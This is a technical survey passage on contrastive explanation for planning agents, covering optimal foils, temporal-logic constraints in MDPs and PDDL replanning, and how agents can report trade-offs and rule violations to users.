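If the optimal foil is worse than the fact, then every behaviour that satisfies φ is worse than the fact. The gap on the right is also the smallest loss that could result from meeting the user's request. Neither conclusion follows from comparing the fact with an arbitrary foil.

Suppose there is also a slow road from the pharmacy to the depot that costs 9. A robot that chose its foil carelessly might use this road and report that the trip would have cost 3 + 9 = 12, which is 8 more than the direct road. The user could reasonably ask whether there was a better route through the pharmacy. If the robot reports the optimal foil instead, the user already knows that every trip through the pharmacy costs at least 4 more than the direct road.

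Optimising also has a drawback, because it favours behaviour that satisfies φ vacuously whenever that behaviour scores better. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) describes a test for vacuous truth, using an agent that crosses a grid under the rule that whenever it visits a square called *act*, it must later visit *reset*. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves, one visiting both squares and the other avoiding *act*. The test checks whether a path would still satisfy the formula if *reset* were impossible. The path that avoids *act* would, so it satisfies the rule vacuously.

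An agent could apply the same test to its foil. The warehouse plan in which Tom took over Jerry's delivery would satisfy "if Jerry unloads the pallet, it is within the window" even if the window never opened. The agent could then tell the user that its foil avoids the request instead of meeting it.

### Limits of the argument

The inequality holds whatever the objective, but how much it justifies depends on the circumstances.

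The optimal foil may be exactly as good as the fact. Kasenberg and colleagues claim only that the agent's behaviour satisfies its formulas "better (or at least not worse)" than any alternative. If the user asks the robot that bought the glasses why it didn't buy the watch, the optimal foil is to buy the watch and leave. This scores just as well, so the truthful answer is that the robot had no reason to prefer the glasses.

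Two foils can also tie with each other. When the user asks why the robot didn't leave with everything, the system describes buying the watch and stealing the glasses. Buying the glasses and stealing the watch would score the same and be much closer to what the robot did, since it did buy the glasses. The user would probably find that foil easier to follow. One remedy is to add a penalty for each departure from the actual behaviour and give it the lowest priority, so that it only breaks ties.

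**Approximate planning.** The argument assumes that the agent found the best behaviour both with and without the constraint. Adding a constraint can never improve an exact planner's result, but it may lead an approximate planner to a better plan that it had missed. Krarup and colleagues treat this as a benefit. A user who suspects that a plan is poor can add a constraint, and if the planner then finds a better plan, the agent should say that the suspicion was right instead of defending its original choice.

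If the search fails to find the best foil, the error goes the other way, and the planner overstates the extra cost. A planner that overlooks the faster road from the pharmacy will report an extra cost of 8 instead of 4. Some planners also compute a lower bound, a cost that no solution can go below. If the planner can prove that every route by the pharmacy costs at least 7, it can correctly report that the request would cost at least 3 more, even if the best route it has found costs 12.

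The foil is optimal for the agent's objective, which may not match what the user wants. Suppose the user urgently needs medicine from the pharmacy, but the robot's objective doesn't include this. The robot can prove that the detour would have added 4 to the plan's cost, but it should still have made the detour. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020) point out in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* that a badly defined reward can lead to behaviour that is unsafe or fails to do what the designers required.

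The comparison is still useful in such cases because it can reveal the mistake. If someone had reversed the priorities in ShopWorld, the robot without money would steal the object. If the user asked why it didn't obey the rule, it would answer that obeying would have meant failing a more important goal. This answer doesn't justify the theft, but the user can see from it that the priorities need fixing. An error in the agent's model of the environment is harder to spot from the answer. If the robot's map gives the wrong cost for a road, both figures it compares may look reasonable.

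The agent computes the foil only when the user asks, so it may not have compared the foil with its plan when it made the original decision. In the route example it did, because backward induction without the constraint already compares 4 with 3 + 5, which is the cost of the foil.

A different planner might reach the same decision without computing that sum. If it inferred from the distance that the road from the pharmacy adds at least 2, it could reject the detour because 3 + 2 is already more than 4. It would then compute the total of 8 for the first time when the user asked.

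The answer would still show what the choice depended on. An agent that minimises cost would have gone by the pharmacy if that route had cost less than 4, whatever method its planner used. An agent could instead record the options it considers while planning and report those. That would describe the decision more faithfully, but it would leave out any alternative the planner never examined, and the user may be asking about one of those.

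### When outcomes are uncertain

So far, each behaviour has had a single outcome. Suppose instead that the direct road to the depot has a cost of 2 on most days but 12 on the one day in five when traffic is heavy. Its average cost is still 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4. On a day with heavy traffic, the robot incurs a cost of 12, which is more than the 8 it would have incurred by way of the pharmacy. Taking the direct road was still the right choice, given what the robot knew at the start. Kasenberg and colleagues raise this problem of "bad luck" as a reason it is unclear how to extend their explanations to uncertain environments.

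If the agent compares policies by their average results instead, the constraint has to concern a probability, because often no policy can guarantee φ. If the pharmacy is sometimes closed, for example, no robot can be certain of collecting medicine there. The optimal foil becomes the policy that solves

maximise V^π(s₀) subject to Pr^π(φ) ≥ p,

where Pr^π(φ) is the probability that policy π satisfies φ, and p is a number between 0 and 1.

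Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan (2018), in *Heuristic Search Planning With Multi-Objective Probabilistic LTL Constraints*, study problems of this kind in which the agent minimises the expected cost of reaching a goal. If the product MDP is small enough to write out in full, the problem becomes a linear programme, which means optimising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Its variables are occupation measures. For each product state (s, q) and action a, the variable x(s, q, a) is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in that state. The constraints are easiest to picture as a flow through a network:

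- No x(s, q, a) is negative.
- One unit of flow enters at the initial state.
- At every other state except the goals, as much flow leaves as enters.
- One unit of flow reaches the goal states in total, so the agent is certain to finish.
- At least p of it reaches goal states in which the agent has satisfied φ.

The programme minimises total cost, the sum of x(s, q, a) times the cost of action a. The solution gives a policy in which the agent in state (s, q) takes action a with probability x(s, q, a) divided by the total flow out of that state.

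In the route example with its original fixed costs, let h be the flow that goes through the pharmacy. The remaining 1 − h takes the direct road, so the expected cost is 4(1 − h) + 8h = 4 + 4h. This cost increases with h, and the constraint is h ≥ p, so the best solution is h = p. With p = 0.5, the robot tosses a coin at the start and drives to the pharmacy on heads or straight to the depot on tails, at an expected cost of 6.

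This policy correctly solves the problem as stated, but it is an awkward explanation. The user asked about going to the pharmacy first, and half the time the policy does what the robot originally did. Its expected cost of 6 also doesn't match any actual trip, since each trip costs 4 or 8. The coin flip comes from the constraint, not from uncertainty in the environment. Whenever satisfying φ raises the expected cost, the lowest-cost policy satisfies it exactly as often as required, which may mean mixing two quite different plans.

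The choice of p can also change the answer a great deal. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example with two places, P₁ and P₂, and three actions. The first action can reach only P₁, with probability 0.6, the second can reach only P₂, with probability 0.8, and the third reaches each place with probability 0.5. The agent can also choose among the actions at random.

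Suppose the agent's only goal is to reach P₁, and the user asks why it didn't try to reach P₂. If p = 0.25, the agent can mix the first and last actions equally, and its chance of reaching P₁ falls only from 0.6 to 0.55. If p = 0.65, it has to mix the last two actions equally, and its chance of reaching P₁ falls to 0.25. How much trying to reach P₂ reduces the chance of reaching P₁ therefore depends on p, which the user almost certainly never mentioned.

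There are several ways around this, each with a drawback. The agent could show the user the whole trade-off between φ and the agent's objective, known as a Pareto curve. For the route, the curve is the straight line 4 + 4p, which is easy to describe. But Etessami and colleagues prove that the number of corners on such a curve can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the MDP, though they also show how to approximate the curve efficiently.

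The agent could rule out random choices. In the route example, it would then go by the pharmacy for any p above 0, at a cost of 8. In general, ruling out random choices requires yes-or-no variables, which usually make a linear programme much harder to solve.

Alternatively, the agent could first maximise the probability of satisfying φ and only then consider cost. This also gives the pharmacy route at a cost of 8, without a coin toss. However, the agent would then accept any cost to raise the probability of satisfying φ from 0.98 to 0.99. If the user would have been content with 0.98, the foil exaggerates the cost of the request.

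The linear programme above counts every visit to a state equally, which suits an agent that adds up costs. An agent that discounts later rewards needs a discounted count, but the probability of satisfying φ must not be discounted, because it doesn't matter how late the agent satisfies it. Kalagarla and colleagues therefore use two sets of occupation measures, a discounted set for the reward and another for the formula. Both sets must describe the same policy, and enforcing this requires yes-or-no variables. Their method covers all of LTL, including formulas such as "visit A infinitely often", but it requires the agent to satisfy the formula with probability 1.

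### Computational cost

The product MDP accounts for most of the computation. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2011) gives its maximum size as |S| × |Q|, the number of environment states times the number of automaton states. With several formulas, the sizes of their automata multiply, so n formulas with two-state automata can make the MDP 2ⁿ times larger.

The shopping robot has one goal and one rule for each item, so with ten items it has 20 formulas. Each state of the shop could then appear in up to 2²⁰ (more than a million) versions, although the robot could never reach many of them. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms take time exponential in the number of formulas, and on their conference poster they call the planner "impractical for nontrivial domains".

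The user's question adds comparatively little to this. The automaton for "pharmacy before depot" has four states, so the product used to find the foil is at most four times the size of the one the agent already used to plan. An agent with many rules may struggle to plan, but if it can, it can usually answer a short question too.

Long formulas are more of a problem. The automaton must be deterministic, with exactly one next state for each input, because otherwise the product would not have well-defined transition probabilities. For LTL in general, a deterministic automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Etessami and colleagues show that the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP, and observe that the MDP is far larger than the formula in typical applications.

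Baumgartner and colleagues measured how large these automata can become. In one of their test problems, four machines on an assembly line have to hand over to each other in the right order. The deterministic automaton for this constraint has 29,979 states, while a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states, needs only 13.

Their method explores the product outwards from the initial state and works out the deterministic automaton only along the paths it explores, so it doesn't have to build either in full beforehand. It uses estimates of cost and of the probability of satisfying each formula to ignore unpromising regions. With a limit of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory, it solved problems that Prism could not. Prism is a widely used verification program that builds the whole product first. The estimates add variables to the linear programme, however, and in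 one problem the estimate for a single formula with a 112-state automaton accounted for about 40 per cent of the variables in the final programme.

Baumgartner and colleagues also claimed a better worst-case running time than earlier methods, but they have since published a correction. The proof relied on an invalid shortcut for simplifying formulas, and the correct algorithm has a higher complexity. The program in their experiments already used the correct version, so the measured results are unaffected.

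## Replanning with the constraint added to a task planner's model

An MDP solver works with the states of the product MDP, and a large problem has too many to write out. A task planner instead takes a short description of the available actions and searches for a single course of action that reaches a goal. To find a foil, an agent can add the user's constraint to this description and run the same planner again.

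### Planning models in PDDL

Most task planners read models written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL state is a collection of facts, such as "Jerry is at shelf 3". Each action has preconditions, which must be true for the action to take place, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Krarup and colleagues use PDDL 2.1, in which actions can also have durations.

Their warehouse has six shelves in a ring, and their model describes a robot's move between neighbouring shelves like this:

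- The move lasts as long as the travel time between the two shelves.
- When it starts, the robot must be at the first shelf and the second must be free.
- As soon as it starts, the second shelf counts as occupied.
- When it ends, the robot is at the second shelf and the first becomes free.

A moving robot blocks both shelves until it arrives. One description covers all the robots and shelves, and the planner fills in the names.

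Every action in PDDL 2.1 has a predictable result, unlike in an MDP, so the solution is a plan (a list of actions with start times) rather than a policy. Actions can overlap, so Tom can set up a shelf while Jerry drives. A metric scores the whole plan, instead of rewards scoring each step. The default metric is the total time from start to finish.

Planners often stop at a good plan without proving that it is the best. Planning with durations can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a model also contains numeric variables such as fuel levels, no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists.

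### The restricted model

Let Π be a planning model, including its actions, initial state, goal and metric, and let φ be the queried property, which is true or false of each plan. Krarup and colleagues define the restricted model Π × φ as one whose plans are all plans for Π that satisfy φ. According to the original model, the agent could therefore have carried out any foil from the restricted model.

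A restricted model can meet the condition while excluding some plans for Π that satisfy φ. The best plan it allows might then not be the optimal foil, so the restricted model must also keep every plan for Π that satisfies φ.

### Forcing an action into the plan

A PDDL goal describes only the final state, which may not show whether Tom ever loaded pallet 2. Krarup and colleagues solve this with bookkeeping facts, which record the robots' actions but don't affect the warehouse.

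To force Tom to load pallet 2 at shelf 6, the compilation (the translation of the constraint into the model) makes three changes:

1. It adds a fact, *has_done*, for each combination of robot, pallet and shelf. All of these facts are false at the start.
2. It replaces the loading action with a copy that also makes the matching *has_done* fact true.
3. It adds *has_done* for Tom, pallet 2 and shelf 6 to the goal.

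Only the loading action can make this fact true, so a plan without that action cannot reach the goal. The fact's two values correspond to the two states of the automaton for F *a*, with false meaning "not yet" and true meaning "done".

To forbid an action instead, the system adds a fact called *not_done* that is true at the start and must be true at the end. Performing the action makes it permanently false. For example, after setting up both shelves, Tom moves from shelf 1 to shelf 2, which looks unnecessary. If the user asks why and the system forbids the move, the plan takes 23.5 minutes instead of 20. Tom would block shelf 1, so Jerry could not deliver pallet 2 there and Tom would have to fetch it himself.

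### Confining an action to a time window

In the original plan, Tom starts setting up shelf 1 at 8.001 minutes. (The planner separates some events by a thousandth of a minute to keep them in order.) Jerry doesn't deliver a pallet there until the end of the plan, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't set up the shelf at least 8 minutes later. The foil must include this action, starting no earlier than 16.001 minutes.

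The compilation replaces the set-up action with two copies. The general copy can run at any time, while the restricted copy can run only inside the window. Three bookkeeping facts ensure that the planner uses the right one:

| Fact about Tom setting up shelf 1 | When it is true | How the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| *can_do* | from 16.001 onwards | The restricted copy requires it |
| *not_done* | from the start, unless Tom sets up shelf 1 with the general copy | The goal requires it |
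| *has_done* | once Tom has set up shelf 1 with the restricted copy | The goal requires it |

If Tom set up shelf 1 with the general copy, *not_done* would become false and the plan would fail, so he has to use the restricted copy, which is unavailable until 16.001. Other set-ups, such as Tom preparing shelf 6, use the general copy because *can_do* never becomes true for them.

Leaving out *has_done* weakens the constraint, so that Tom need not set up shelf 1 at all, but if he does, he must do it inside the window. If the action must happen inside the window but may also happen outside it, the compilation keeps the original action instead of the general copy.

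### Checking the warehouse plan

The foil that Krarup and colleagues give for this question takes 27.5 minutes, 7.5 minutes longer than the original plan. They explain that Tom is still at shelf 1 when Jerry is ready to deliver pallet 2, so Jerry has to wait for him to leave.

However, Tom starts the set-up at 17.000, when the window has been open since 16.001 and he has been at shelf 1 with nothing else to do since minute 8. The last column below shows what happens if he starts as soon as the window opens and the later actions move earlier too.

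| Event (time in minutes) | Original plan | Printed foil | Foil without the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom starts setting up shelf 1 | 8.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Tom reaches shelf 2, leaving shelf 1 free | 13.0 | 22.0 | 21.0 |
| Jerry has loaded pallet 2 at shelf 6 | 14.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Jerry leaves for shelf 1 | 14.5 | 22.0 | 21.0 |
| Jerry finishes unloading | 20.0 | 27.5 | 26.5 |

The printed foil is therefore not optimal. Delaying the set-up adds at most 6.5 minutes, so the system overstates the added time by at least a minute. The figure of 6.5 also follows from the original plan. Shelf 1 is free 1.5 minutes before Jerry is ready to leave for it, so an 8-minute delay holds up the delivery by only 6.5 minutes.

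The printed foil also has Jerry set up shelf 3, which nobody uses. This gets him to shelf 6 a minute later, but the plan finishes at the same time because he has to wait there for Tom anyway. A user comparing the two plans might still think the delay made the extra setup necessary.

One remedy is to keep looking for a better foil after finding the first. Sarwar (2026), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, applies replanning to systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a moving car. His tool searches for a better foil by repeatedly changing the model and replanning, using bisection to halve the remaining range at each step. In the warehouse, the optimal foil must take between 20 and 27.5 minutes, so a planner could first look for one that takes less than 23.75. If it found none, it would try 25.6 and then 26.6, a limit that would allow the plan without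 the wait.

### Asking one question after another

A single foil may not satisfy the user, so Krarup and colleagues treat explanation as a repeated process:

1. The user asks a question about a plan.
2. The system compiles the question into a restricted model.
3. The original planner looks for a plan for that model.
4. A separate program, VAL, checks the new plan against the original model.
5. The system shows the two plans side by side, and the user stops or asks another question.

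*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) had already proposed building such a system as a wrapper around an existing planner. Users can keep a planner they trust, and developers don't have to modify it. VAL can catch a faulty compilation that lets the planner produce an impossible plan. VAL doesn't check whether the foil is optimal, so a plan with a needless wait can still pass.

The user can apply the next question to the original model or to any restricted model so far, which produces a tree of models. Along a branch the constraints accumulate:

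Π × φ₁, then (Π × φ₁) × φ₂, then ((Π × φ₁) × φ₂) × φ₃, and so on.

The process may end with the user accepting the original plan, accepting one of the foils, or rejecting them all. The system cannot tell which, because it has no access to the user's idea of a good plan.

The delays from separate constraints don't simply add up. Krarup and colleagues' system gives the same 23.5-minute foil for three different requests: that Tom load pallet 2, that Tom not move from shelf 1 to shelf 2, and that Jerry unload pallet 2 only between minutes 11 and 13. Tom delivers pallet 2 in this foil, which satisfies all three requests. Each request alone adds 3.5 minutes, and so do all three together. A system that accumulates constraints should therefore compare each new foil with the previous one as well as with the original plan. Otherwise the user may attribute a delay to the latest request when an earlier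 one caused it.

### Planning time

Each of these compilations handles one type of question. A more general method would turn any LTL formula into an automaton and write the automaton into the PDDL model. Krarup and colleagues decided against this, citing Edelkamp's *On the Compilation of Plan Constraints and Preferences* (2006). They argue, without testing it themselves, that compiling LTL through Büchi automata, which read infinite sequences, can scale very poorly and would be too slow for a conversation. They still expect LTL to help define a richer language for questions in future.

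They did test how their own compilations affect planning, using problems from international planning competitions. The first experiment covered three domains:

- Crew Planning, which schedules astronauts' work, meals and sleep on the International Space Station;
- Depots, in which trucks and hoists move and stack crates;
- Elevators, in which lifts of different speeds carry people between floors.

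They chose four problems from each domain and randomly generated ten questions of each of the seven types, making 840 restricted models. The planner, POPF, had three minutes for each model, or six for one difficult Depots problem.

Krarup and colleagues report that the constraints had little effect on planning time. For every problem they plotted, the median increase was below 4 seconds. Both extremes came from the difficult Depots problem, where one constraint added 117 seconds to planning time and another reduced it by 245 seconds.

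These figures measure the time to the *first* plan, since Krarup and colleagues considered it unfair to compare times after further optimisation. A user who wants a good foil may have to wait much longer. The figures also leave out the 86 models for which POPF found no plan in time, about one in ten. Their failure table gives these totals for each type of question:

| Type of constraint | No plan found, out of 120 |
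|---|---|
| Remove an action | 30 |
| Allow an action only inside a time window | 18 |
| Require an action inside a time window | 13 |
| Delay or advance an action | 11 |
| Reverse the order of two actions | 9 |
| Add an action | 5 |
| Replace an action at a given point | 0 |

Removing an action was also the most common request in their study of users' questions. In the two easiest Crew Planning problems, POPF found no plan for any of the 20 removals. One of the original plans had only 12 actions, so many of them may have been essential. If so, no planner could have found a plan without them. POPF did not prove this, so a user who receives no plan cannot tell whether the request is impossible or the planner needs more time.

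Replacing an action never failed, probably because the system keeps the original plan up to that point and has less left to plan.

A second experiment used ten problems each from Crew Planning, Elevators and ZenoTravel, in which aircraft make deliveries with limited fuel. Krarup and colleagues added random constraints one at a time, up to 12, keeping the earlier ones, and gave POPF five minutes each time. They left out replacements, since these make the remaining problem smaller.

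In 20 of the 30 problems, POPF still found a plan after all 12 constraints had been added. Planning time usually jumped because of a single constraint instead of rising steadily, and sometimes fell again after the next one. The increase from one constraint to the next was statistically significant in only four problems, but with at most 12 constraints per problem, the test could easily have missed increases in the others.

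Both experiments show that conversational replanning is feasible on problems of this size. They provide weaker evidence about real conversations, in which users ask about particular weaknesses instead of choosing actions at random.

### Actions that serve no purpose

Forcing an action into a plan doesn't make the action useful. In the foil where Tom sets up shelf 4, nobody uses the shelf. The detour adds three minutes because it makes Tom late at shelf 6, and Jerry has to wait at shelf 5 until Tom leaves.

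Krarup and colleagues tried to prevent this with a compilation that tracks what the requested action contributes. It marks every fact the action makes true. Any later action that relies on a marked fact can pass the mark on to its own effects. A plan is valid only if at least one of the original goals ends up marked.

The planner satisfied this requirement in an unhelpful way. Tom sets up shelf 4, later puts pallet 1 on it, then immediately picks it up again and carries it to shelf 6. The set-up now leads to a goal, because Tom could not have put the pallet on shelf 4 without it. But Tom never needed to put the pallet there, and this plan takes 29 minutes, 9 more than the original.

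Krarup and colleagues recognise the problem and refer to a stricter standard from Fink and Yang's *Formalizing Plan Justifications* (1992). An action is perfectly justified if no group of actions that includes it can be removed without making the plan invalid. Tom's set-up fails this test, because the plan still works without the set-up, unloading and reloading. Finding a foil that passes might take many rounds of forbidding one of the redundant actions, replanning, and checking for a new redundant group. Krarup and colleagues leave this for future work.

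Until then, an agent could check its foil for such groups and report what it finds. "I could have set up shelf 4, but it would have taken three more minutes and I found no use for it" is a reasonable answer, and more informative than a 29-minute plan that gives the action an artificial purpose.

### Alternatives better than the original plan

Sometimes the foil is better than the original plan. In the difficult Depots problem, a randomly generated replacement shortened the plan by a third, from about 256 to 171 units of time. Such improvements were common in the harder problems but did not occur in the easiest ones, where POPF had probably already found the best plan.

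A constraint can help the planner by ruling out dead ends that look promising. It can also change the planner's estimates or the order in which it tries actions. Finding a better plan with the constraint therefore doesn't prove that the user's suggestion was good. An agent could test this by removing the constraint and asking for a plan at least as short as the new one. If it found one without the suggested action, the constraint would have helped the search even though a plan that short didn't need the action.

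The agent can adopt the better plan immediately, because every plan for the restricted model is also a plan for the original. It should also correct its earlier answers. For example, if it had told the user that another request would add 10 units to the original plan's 256, it should now say that the request would add 95 units to the new plan's 171.

### Schedules with penalties

Merhout and Inclezan compute alternatives in much the same way for their nurse-scheduling program. They use Answer Set Programming, in which a programmer writes logical rules and a solver finds a set of facts that obeys them. The schedule lists every nurse's shift on every day, so a question about one shift can be added as a single rule, without bookkeeping facts. The solver then runs again, minimising the penalties for broken policies.

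For example, a user asks why a nurse called Zelda has Saturday 3 February off. The program forbids that day off and finds a schedule with a penalty of 3, because the schedule breaks Zelda's preference for her first day off each week to be a Saturday. The program gives this broken preference as its explanation. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a related answer, a list of the goals the agent would have to give up.

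Another user asks why Howard doesn't have the day shift on 8 February. This time the solver doesn't finish its search within the five-second limit, so the program uses the latest schedule the solver has found. In that schedule, Yanni has to work a night shift although she prefers days, which again adds a penalty of 3.

The program then displays the message that "all possible schedules would violate policies" if Howard had the day shift, but the solver has not proved this. The program adds a note that other schedules may violate different policies, but the note omits the possibility that one might violate none. The result supports only the claim that the best schedule the solver found in five seconds would override Yanni's preference.

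## Comparing the two behaviours and stating the difference

Once the agent has computed a foil, it has two courses of action and a score for each. A list of every difference between them would usually be long and mostly irrelevant. Giving only the scores would be shorter, but a user who doesn't know which number stands for which rule couldn't interpret (0, 0) against (1, −1). The agent has to pick out the differences that account for its choice and express them in terms the user understands.

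### Proving that a rule was broken

When the agent's objectives are formulas, it can report which formulas each behaviour fails. Kasenberg and colleagues support each failure with minimal evidence, the same kind of time-stamped facts that their system uses to correct a false premise. Each fact pairs a time step with a proposition or its negation, such as "at step 2, not *bought*". For a trajectory τ that fails a formula χ, the minimal evidence is the smallest set E that meets two conditions:

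- everything in E is true of τ;
- any trajectory for which E is true fails χ, whatever else happens in it.

The robot that has no money leaves at once, whereas in the foil it steals the object. Three facts prove that the foil breaks the rule against shoplifting: at step 2 the robot is outside, it is holding the object, and it has not bought it. All three are needed, because without the last, for example, the robot might have paid.

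The system proves that the robot's actual behaviour fails the goal of leaving with the object by reporting that the robot was not holding it at step 0 or at step 1. Proving that an "eventually" goal failed requires a fact for every step, so the proof for a 200-step trip would contain at least 200 facts, which a person would sum up as "I never had it".

There may be more than one smallest set of facts. In the example above, "still inside at step 0" would work as well as "not holding the object at step 0", because the goal requires both being outside and holding the object. Only the second can be summarised as "I never had it", but counting facts alone gives no basis for choosing it.

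Kasenberg and colleagues designed minimal evidence for someone who fully understands the formula but has not seen the trajectory. They acknowledge that their design assumes this and that the system should adapt to what its user knows. Someone who knows that the trip ends when the robot leaves the shop needs only one fact about the failed goal, that the robot was empty-handed at the end.

The proof of a failed goal also depends on the trajectory being over, because a longer one might still achieve the goal. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) makes this explicit by considering only trajectories of the same length. It also defines a counterpart to evidence, a set of facts whose change would reverse the outcome, with no unnecessary changes.

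Their example is a delivery agent that must eventually serve every request and must charge immediately after its battery runs low. In a two-step trajectory, it receives a request at each step, delivers nothing, and has a low battery at the second step. The low battery alone proves a violation, because the agent has no next step in which to charge.

One way to reverse the outcome is to add a delivery at the first step, remove the second request, and remove the low battery. None of these three changes can be left out. But a delivery at the second step would serve both requests, so adding that delivery and removing the low battery is enough. A system that looks only for changes it can leave out could therefore give the user a longer list than necessary.

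These changes edit the record of what happened, and the agent may not have been able to make them. For example, it cannot choose whether a customer makes a request. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026) avoids impossible alternatives by considering only trajectories that the system can produce. It looks for a trajectory that lacks the property in question and is as close as possible to the original, then lists the inputs and time steps at which the two differ. This list is easy to check, but the closest alternative may not be the best one for the agent's objective.

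### The shopping robot's answers

In the shop with two items, the robot has bought the glasses, and the user asks why it didn't leave with everything. The system stores the type of answer, the foil, the formulas that the fact fails, and the formulas that the foil fails. It stores the evidence for each failure with the formula.

The first reply, that this would have violated more important rules, follows a sentence pattern for that type of answer. To answer the follow-up questions, the system takes the alternative actions from the foil and the broken rule from the foil's failures, so it does not have to plan again.

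The user can then ask, "How would that have been worse?" The robot replies that leaving with glasses it had not bought is worse than not leaving with the watch. Only this reply states the whole trade-off, because it compares the foil's violations with the fact's. A user who stops after the first answer knows that some rule outweighs the request, but not which rule or what the robot gave up to keep it.

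To produce such replies, the system has to turn formulas into clauses that fit into English sentences. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) is mainly about this step. The replies name the objects involved but leave out the time-stamped facts, which the system keeps in case the user wants proof.

The evidence printed for this dialogue stops one step too early, so it would not convince a careful user. The robot picks up the glasses, buys them and leaves, so it is outside at step 3. The evidence that it failed to leave with the watch covers only steps 0, 1 and 2, when it was still in the shop. The foil has four actions, so the theft happens at step 4, but the evidence places it at step 3. These are probably errors in the table, since the simpler examples number the steps correctly.

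The stored lists can also contain failures that the fact and the foil share. If the robot also had to be home by noon and would have been late either way, its lateness would appear in both lists. By Lipton's standard, the lateness cannot explain the choice, because both behaviours share it. Kasenberg and colleagues leave it to the interface to remove such items.

The dialogue ends with the ranking of the rules. If the user asks why theft is worse than coming home without the watch, the robot can only report that its rule against theft has higher priority, not why whoever set that priority chose it.

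### Gains and losses in named qualities

Many agents weigh several objectives against each other instead of ranking rules. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, describe a robot that plans its route across a building by minimising a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and intrusion on people. The total would mean little to a user, so the explanation reports each quantity separately.

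The system reports each quality in a way that suits how it is measured:

- For events that can be counted, such as collisions, it gives the expected number, for example 0.8.
- For quantities with a standard unit, such as travel time, it gives the expected amount, for example 10 minutes.
- For qualities with no standard unit, such as intrusiveness, it gives the expected number of events at each level, for example "non-intrusive at 5 locations and somewhat intrusive at 2".

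The planner assigns penalty points to the levels of intrusiveness, but a total of 7 points, for example, would be meaningless to anyone who did not choose the points. Describing the levels in words avoids this problem, but it requires the designer to record in the model what each quality depends on, such as whether a location is public or private and how many obstacles lie along a path.

To find alternatives, the system takes each quality in turn and looks for the best policy that improves it by at least a set amount. If the amount is too small, the alternative will be almost identical to the original and show the user very little. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore recommend a larger amount and let the planner fall short of it, with a penalty. They also exclude policies that make random choices, partly because the remaining policies are easier to describe.

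Each alternative is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy available to the planner improves one quality without making another worse. The system then fills in a template. The robot says which qualities it could improve and by how much, shows the alternative on a map, and says which other qualities would get worse and by how much. It then says that the improvement is not worth the deterioration. If a quality is already as good as it can be, the robot says so instead.

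In one of the paper's examples, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. If the routes are equally intrusive, the user can infer that the robot weights one collision at least as heavily as 5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 extra minutes, because otherwise it would have taken the shorter route.

A slower alternative with fewer expected collisions would narrow this down further. Suppose the robot also rejects a route that takes 3 minutes longer and has 0.1 fewer expected collisions. It must then treat a collision as no worse than a delay of 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 minutes. From the two answers, the user learns that the robot values avoiding a collision at between 12.5 and 30 minutes, and can decide whether this is reasonable. The template's closing words, "not worth it", restate the robot's preference without giving a reason.

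In this method the agent, not the user, chooses the foils. That suits a user who wants to know the robot's priorities and has no particular alternative in mind, but not one who asks why the robot didn't go through the library, because the selected alternatives might not include a route through it. Sukkerd and colleagues mention that the required improvement could come from a user's question, such as "Why didn't you take a route that is 5 minutes shorter?", but this would still not allow a question about the library.

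An agent could use the same kind of statement for a foil that satisfies the user's formula, but such a foil may not improve any quality. Every alternative that Sukkerd and colleagues' system selects improves at least one, whereas the best route through the library might be slower, riskier and more intrusive than the original. The agent should then say that the library route has no advantage by any measure in its model, which may prompt the user to mention a benefit that the model leaves out.

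### Expected results and actual results

An agent can choose correctly and still get a bad result, as the delivery robot did when it met heavy traffic. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) gives an example in which the user's suggestion would have turned out better.

A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state. The agent keeps a belief, a probability for each state it might be in, and updates it with each observation. In the example, a robot searches a grid for a hidden target that is equally likely to be in any cell. When the robot is within one cell of the target, its sensor gives unreliable hints. Finding the target earns 500 and ends the search, and visiting a particular cell of interest earns 3.

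The robot follows its optimal policy and finds the target in a corner. The user, who can now see where the target was, draws a different path, straight to the cell of interest and then straight to the target. In this run, the user's path would have scored 334.154, while the robot scored 270.180. These scores fit a discount factor of 0.95, with the user's path reaching the target in 8 moves and the robot in 12.

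The robot could not have known that the target was in that corner. To compare the two behaviours fairly, Kraske and colleagues average over every place the target might have been. They divide the reward into features, such as visiting the cell of interest and finding the target, and calculate how often each policy can expect to reach each feature, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these feature expectations by the rewards and adding the results gives the value of each policy:

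| Behaviour | Cell of interest (reward 3) | Target (reward 500) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.036 | 0.731 | 365.6 |
| User's path | 0.684 | 0.296 | 150.1 |

The optimal policy is worth more than twice as much as the alternative. The features show that this is because it gives up most visits to the cell of interest, which are worth little, for a much better chance of finding the target.

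The features still need careful wording, because discounting makes them smaller than the actual probabilities. The figures for the user's path match a path that covers 9 cells of a 25-cell grid. That path would find the target 9 ÷ 25 = 36 per cent of the time, although the value in the table is 0.296. The optimal policy must find the target at least 73.1 per cent of the time, which is at least twice as often. Kraske and colleagues write "about twice as often" in their sample explanation, which is a reasonable summary, but a user could not read it directly from the two numbers.

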